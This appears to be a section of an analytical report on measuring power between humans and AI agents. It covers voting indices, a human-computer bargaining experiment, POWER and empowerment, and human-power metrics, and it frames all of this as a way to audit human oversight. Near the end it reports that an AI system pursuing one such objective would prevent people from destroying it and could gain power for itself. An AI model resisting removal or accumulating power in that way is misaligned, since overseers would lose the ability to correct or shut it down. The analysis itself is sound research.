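Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the random-voting model behind the Banzhaf measure on American and European election results. Under Penrose's square-root law, an electorate 100 times as large would cut a random voter's chance of deciding the result to a tenth. They found that the chance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, so it would drop to about a hundredth.

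The model fails because it predicts far closer results in large elections than actually occur. If the yes share is instead equally likely to be anything from 40 to 60 per cent, however many people vote, a voter's chance of deciding the result is about 5 divided by the number of voters.

| Voters | Chance of deciding the result, random voting | Chance if the yes share varies evenly from 40 to 60 per cent |
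|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | 0.000005 |

Random voting overstates the chance by a factor of 16 in the smaller electorate and 160 in the larger one. This affects how many votes each state in a federation should have if every citizen is to have equal power. Under the random model, a state's votes should grow with the square root of its population, but Gelman, Katz and Bafumi's results support votes roughly in proportion to population. If 100 humans and 10,000 AI agents each elected a delegate, the first rule would give the agents' delegate 10 times as many votes as the humans', and the second would give it 100 times as many. Neither rule settles whether agents should have votes according to their number, which an operator can increase by making copies.

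The economist Max Albert made a more basic objection in 2003, calling the voting power approach "measurement without theory". He argued that an index that implies nothing about how people will vote cannot be contradicted by their actual votes, so it neither predicts nor explains anything. He considered the approach a branch of probability theory that political scientists can ignore.

Felsenthal, Machover, Leech and the philosopher Christian List replied in *In Defence of Voting Power Analysis* (2003). On Felsenthal and Machover's account, a priori power is a property of the decision rule. People who design a constitution do not know what its members will want in 20 years, so they have reason to leave preferences out. The equal chances reflect that ignorance and are not a forecast of any particular vote. A study of how members behave instead measures their actual power under current conditions.

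This reply works for the list of winning coalitions, which election results cannot refute. It works less well for the coin tosses, because Straffin's homogeneity assumption also treats yes and no alike but leads to the Shapley–Shubik index. Ignorance alone therefore does not determine which index to use. Some uses of an index can also be tested. Leech's comparison with British shareholdings, for example, tested the indices against outside evidence about who had control.

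If the nine-seat board's voting rule will outlast several generations of AI models, the a priori index is a reasonable way to compare rules, because nobody knows how the later models will vote. It is a poor way to report how much control the present agents have, since an analyst can observe or test them. Under random voting, about 49 per cent of the board's motions would split five to four and only 0.4 per cent would be unanimous. If 40 of the last 100 motions were unanimous, the random model is wrong for this board, although five votes are still enough to pass a motion.

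### How outcomes respond to changed preferences

Ex post power, which Napel and Widgrén defined in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, depends on both the rules and the players' behaviour. To compute it, the analyst models how players with given preferences would act under the rules, then changes one player's preferences slightly and measures how far the outcome moves per unit of change.

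Suppose an AI system proposes a budget and a human can only accept or reject it. If the human rejects it, the budget stays at 2 million dollars. Each has an ideal budget and wants the result to be as close to it as possible. The system's ideal is 9 million dollars, and the system knows the human's ideal.

| Human's ideal | Highest budget the human accepts | System's proposal | Effect of raising the human's ideal by 0.1 million | Effect of raising the system's ideal by 0.1 million |
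|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 8 million | 8 million | +0.2 million | None |
| 7 million | 12 million | 9 million | None | +0.1 million |

When the human's ideal is 5 million, the human has an ex post power of 2 and the system has none. When the ideal is 7 million, the human has none and the system has 1. If the human's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 10 million, the human's average ex post power is 0.88 and the system's is 0.56, whereas a voting index would give each of them one half.

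This human also approves every proposal, yet their preferences determine the budget in 44 per cent of cases. To test for this kind of influence, an organisation could change what it tells the system about the human's preferences and see whether the proposals change.

The example also shows that a human can influence the outcome without benefiting from it. A human whose ideal budget is 5 million, and who would get 2 million by rejecting the proposal, ends up with 8 million because the system can propose the largest budget the human will tolerate. Since 8 million is as far from the ideal as 2 million, the human is no better off than if they had rejected the proposal.

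### Power and luck

People can also get what they want without having any influence. In *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980), Barry separated a person's *success*, the chance of getting the outcome they want, into *luck* and *decisiveness*. Luck is the chance that they would get it without trying, and decisiveness is what their trying adds. If a policy would pass 80 per cent of the time without someone's support and 85 per cent with it, a supporter's success is 85 per cent, of which 80 points are luck and 5 are decisiveness.

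Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano developed this distinction for voting in *Assessing Success and Decisiveness in Voting Situations* (2005). They start with the decision rule and a probability for every possible pattern of votes, without assuming that votes are random. A voter's success is the probability of voting for the winning side. Decisiveness is the probability that the result would have changed if the voter had voted the other way.

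With random votes, each figure determines the other, as Penrose observed. A voter is decisive with probability β′, the absolute Banzhaf measure, and a decisive voter always gets the result they voted for. Otherwise the others have already settled the result, and the voter agrees with it half the time. Therefore

success = β′ + ½(1 − β′) = ½ + ½β′

If all nine board members vote separately, each has a β′ of 0.27 and a success rate of 0.64. If the four agents form a bloc that votes at random, each human has a β′ of 0.06 and a success rate of 0.53.

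Suppose that the bloc always votes the same way as most of the humans. The human majority then always wins, so each human's success rate rises to 0.69, which is higher than on a board with nine separate voters. Whether the humans also have more control depends on why the agents agree with them.

| Why the bloc agrees with the human majority | Human's success rate | Chance that changing one human's vote changes the result |
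|---|---|---|
| The agents wait for the humans' votes and copy the majority | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| The agents reach the same view by themselves | 0.69 | 0 |

In the second case, at least seven of the nine members are always on the winning side, so no single vote decides the outcome. Both cases produce identical voting records. An analyst could distinguish them by having one human switch sides in trial votes where the other four humans are evenly split, and checking whether the agents switch too.

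Humans may reasonably value agents that share their views, since most people want a good result from a decision. But their success then depends on the agents continuing to agree with them. If an update made the bloc of agents vote at random, each human's success rate would fall from 0.69 to 0.53, even with the same voting rule.

Chin and colleagues define control as being able to choose realistic goals and dependably reach them, excluding any goal that is "a foregone conclusion". By this definition, humans do not control a decision if their wishes just happen to match what the agents would do anyway. Chin and colleagues also argue that AI can make humans lose control by disrupting what humans do, even if no AI system gains control.

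### An experiment with people and software agents

If an index measures bargaining power, people who negotiate in a weighted voting game should get shares that follow it. The evidence is mixed. *Human-computer Coalition Formation in Weighted Voting Games* (Mash, Fairstein and colleagues, 2020) cites two earlier experiments. In one, payments were similar to the Shapley value, or positively correlated with it, in over 60 per cent of cases. In the other, which had three players, equal division described over 80 per cent of outcomes.

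The researchers' own experiment tested whether indices help predict which offers people accept. In each game, five players each had between 1 and 9 votes, and a coalition with at least 10 votes could divide 100 points. A randomly chosen proposer named a coalition and offered each member a share. If any member refused, nobody was paid in that round. The game ended after three failed rounds. They first collected 343 proposals from 180 games among 111 students, who earned money according to their points.

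They then trained a statistical model to predict acceptance from the proposer's and responder's votes, shares and power indices. They scored it by how often it rated a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen rejected one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Index used in the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Extended Deegan–Packel | 0.721 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.719 |
| Banzhaf | 0.717 |
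| Deegan–Packel | 0.717 |

The extended index counts only coalitions that include the proposer and no unnecessary partner, and divides the points in proportion to votes. The differences between the indices are tiny compared with the variation between parts of the data (a standard deviation of about 0.09). The models also took each player's votes and the offered shares as inputs, so we can't tell from a score of 0.72 how much the indices added. A model with the votes and shares but no index would have been a better comparison than guessing.

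People's offers often departed from the index. In 41 per cent of offers, a responder with a higher extended Deegan–Packel index got no more than a weaker one, or two equally powerful responders got different shares. People rejected most of these offers. In one game, the players had 6, 2, 2, 2 and 1 votes, and no coalition could win without the player with 6 votes, whose Shapley–Shubik index is one half. The proposer was the player with 1 vote, who has no swings and an index of zero. This player asked for 30 points and offered the player with 6 votes only 15. The right to propose gave the proposer a bargaining position that the list of winning coalitions does not show.

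In the second part, 107 more people played in groups of four humans and one software agent. Each agent combined an index with the model's predictions to choose the offer with the highest expected return. All three types of agent asked for more than human proposers did. Agents using the extended Deegan–Packel and Shapley–Shubik indices earned significantly more than human proposers, while agents using the Banzhaf index did not. The Shapley–Shubik agent made only 44 proposals and the Banzhaf agent 57, so the ranking between them is uncertain.

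Part of the agents' advantage came from forming smaller coalitions. About 23 per cent of the coalitions that people formed included someone they did not need, and each extra member took a share and could refuse the deal. The results support using an index together with data about how people respond, but do not show that an index alone predicts how people will divide a prize. Because the bargaining was over points, the results also provide little evidence about influence over policy.

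### POWER

Researchers in AI safety have developed other measures for agents that act step by step in an environment instead of voting. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent a goal by a *reward function* R, which assigns a number to every state of the environment. An agent's POWER in state s is

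POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect from state s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts the current state's reward because the agent has no control over it. The first bracket puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent can move to any one of k states and stay there. Its POWER is then k/(k + 1), the expected value of the highest of k random rewards. That is 0.67 with two states and 0.83 with five. An agent that can reach only one state still scores 0.5, the average reward.

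The definition assumes that the agent always makes the best choice. Turner and colleagues point out that this gives you the power to win the lottery, because one of the tickets you could choose is the winner. They therefore define another version that uses the choices an agent would actually make. In their example, five final states are reachable, but the agent would need an implausible amount of luck to discover how to reach two of them. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the agent scores 0.5 if it acts at random, 0.75 once it knows how to reach three of the states, and 0.83 if it knows how to reach all five. Under the first definition, a human who may reject any proposal similarly has the power to block bad ones, even if they cannot recognise them.

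Stavrianos extends POWER to several players in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*. A player's POWER is then what it could get by its best reply to the others' current strategies, averaged over its possible goals. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* reports a proof from this work that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss.

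For example, in Matching Pennies with a prize of 1, if both players choose heads or tails at random, neither can expect more than one half, so their POWER sums to 1. If the human always shows heads and the AI agent still plays at random, the agent could win every time by changing its strategy. Its POWER is then 1 while the human's is still one half, for a total of 1.5. The total can never be less than 1, because the players' payoffs sum to 1 and each player's best reply is worth at least what that player already gets. In a game where both players receive the same payoff, both can have high POWER. AI agents can therefore gain POWER without humans losing any, whereas on the Shapley–Shubik index a gain for AI agents is always a loss for humans.

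### Empowerment and human-power metrics

*Empowerment*, an older measure from information theory, is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the later state of the world. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, so an agent that can reach two states has 1 bit. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. In one of their examples, it keeps alternating between two values as the number of steps grows.

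Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a metric for humans that takes people's limitations into account. It starts with a list of goals a person might have and a model of how the person would act on each. Let C be the probability that the person achieves a given goal, reduced if it takes a long time. The person's power in bits is

I = log₂ Σ C²

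where the sum covers every goal on the list. Squaring favours reliable achievement, so two goals that the person is sure to achieve count for more than four that succeed half the time. The exponent can be any number above 1, and they argue that 2 is a natural choice. Heitzig and Potham's earlier *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives algorithms that compute such a metric by working backwards from the end of a process or approximate it with reinforcement learning.

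The approval example shows how these measures differ. Suppose the AI agent has proposed a payment, and the human wants either to let it through or to stop it. A human who wants to let it through always succeeds. POWER uses rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the Heitzig–Potham metric ignores delay.

| How often the human stops an unwanted payment | Absolute Banzhaf | Empowerment | POWER, best choices | POWER, actual choices | Heitzig–Potham metric |
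|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| Three times in four | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.64 bits |
| Never | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

The Banzhaf measure, empowerment and the standard version of POWER do not distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves everything. The other two measures do, but only if the analyst knows how the reviewer behaves, so using them requires the results of a test with planted proposals.

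The difference also matters when an AI system decides how many options to show people. Suppose a person picks the option they want with probability e³/(e³ + k − 1), where k is the number of options. Increasing k from 19 to 100 raises empowerment from 4.2 to 6.6 bits, but it lowers the person's power on the Heitzig–Potham metric from 2.4 to 1.5 bits, because their chance of picking the option they want falls from 53 to 17 per cent.

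Heitzig and Potham designed their metric as an objective for AI systems to pursue, and they combine individual scores to protect the people with the least power. With one of their settings, if two people score 1 bit each and one drops to zero, no gain for the other can make up for the loss. However, the metric covers only humans. They acknowledge that an AI system could raise people's scores while gaining even more power for itself, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

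A high score also does not mean people can remove the system. In an analysis of a simple case, a system pursuing this objective would usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because its help increases their power in other matters. An auditor who wants to know whether humans can remove an AI system should therefore measure that ability separately.

### Four requirements for a measure

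Oberman also sets out four requirements for measuring how much power a person loses to an AI adviser. The measure should not depend on assumed probabilities for people's goals. It should reflect the ability to steer outcomes, not the luck of already having good ones. The adviser's power should be zero if its messages have no effect, and should equal that of an AI acting directly if the person always obeys. Finally, the difference between two values should show how much power the person has lost.

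Oberman rejects POWER on the first two requirements. The objection on the second, luck, is correct. If all rewards lie between 0.9 and 1, an agent with only one possible future has a POWER of 0.95. Comparing states that share the same rewards reduces this problem, since the agent with no choice then scores lowest. On the first requirement, Turner and colleagues accept that POWER depends on the assumed distribution of rewards, but their theorems identify states that have more POWER under most rearrangements of the rewards among states.

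Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves that many sets of options cannot be ranked by power without some knowledge of the agent's goals. Oberman's example compares a wealthy person who cannot leave the house with a poor person who can. Similarly, if humans control hiring and AI agents control spending, it may be impossible to say who has more power without first deciding how much each kind of control matters.

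Oberman argues that empowerment meets the first two requirements but cannot measure loss because it does not account for what people value. This criticism is fair, since losing the choice between two office colours reduces a person's empowerment by 1 bit, the same as losing the choice of whether an AI system stays switched on.

Oberman treats the Heitzig–Potham metrics as the closest alternative and finds no fault with them on these requirements. But they do not fully separate steering from luck, because a goal that is certain to come about counts in full even if the person has no choice. Suppose a company will open an office at site A, B or C. The result depends on which goals are on the list:

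| Goals on the list | Site A is certain and the person has no choice | The person chooses the site |
|---|---|---|
| Each single site | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Each single site, each pair of sites, and any site at all | 2 bits | 2.81 bits |

With the longer list, a person with no choice scores 2 bits, because four of the seven goals are satisfied anyway. The metrics also weight every goal on the list equally, which is much like assuming that all the goals are equally likely, so the objection to POWER on the first requirement applies to them too.

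Oberman's own measure is the value that a person can guarantee whatever the adviser says. Suppose someone has come to follow an assistant's advice 60 per cent of the time, and the assistant always recommends what the person would have done anyway. The person still gets the full value of 1 per round, but can now guarantee only 0.4. Oberman's index of loss takes the assistant's good behaviour into account, so the loss is zero. The fall in the guarantee from 1 to 0.4 appears only if the analyst reports it separately. The same problem arises with AI agents that already agree with humans, and a single number is not enough to describe it.

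The absolute Banzhaf measure, β′, also meets some of these requirements. A player with no swings scores 0, and one who decides every outcome scores 1. The measure needs no probabilities for goals, but it assumes probabilities for votes. A fall in β′ translates into a loss of success only when votes are random, in which case the probability of success is ½ + ½β′.

### An index of groups and organisations

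An index of "AI power" may also measure something other than the power of AI agents. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) propose a composite indicator of how power is distributed among the groups with a stake in AI. It would combine the bases, means, scope and degree of each group's power, which are close to the terms Dahl used to describe power relations. Experts would settle its exact form and content through a process inspired by the Delphi method, which collects expert opinions over several rounds.

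The proposed index compares organisations and groups of people, but not AI agents. It could help show whether AI companies are gaining power relative to governments or the public. If a company's score rose after it deployed 10,000 agents, an analyst would still have to find out whether the company could direct those agents.
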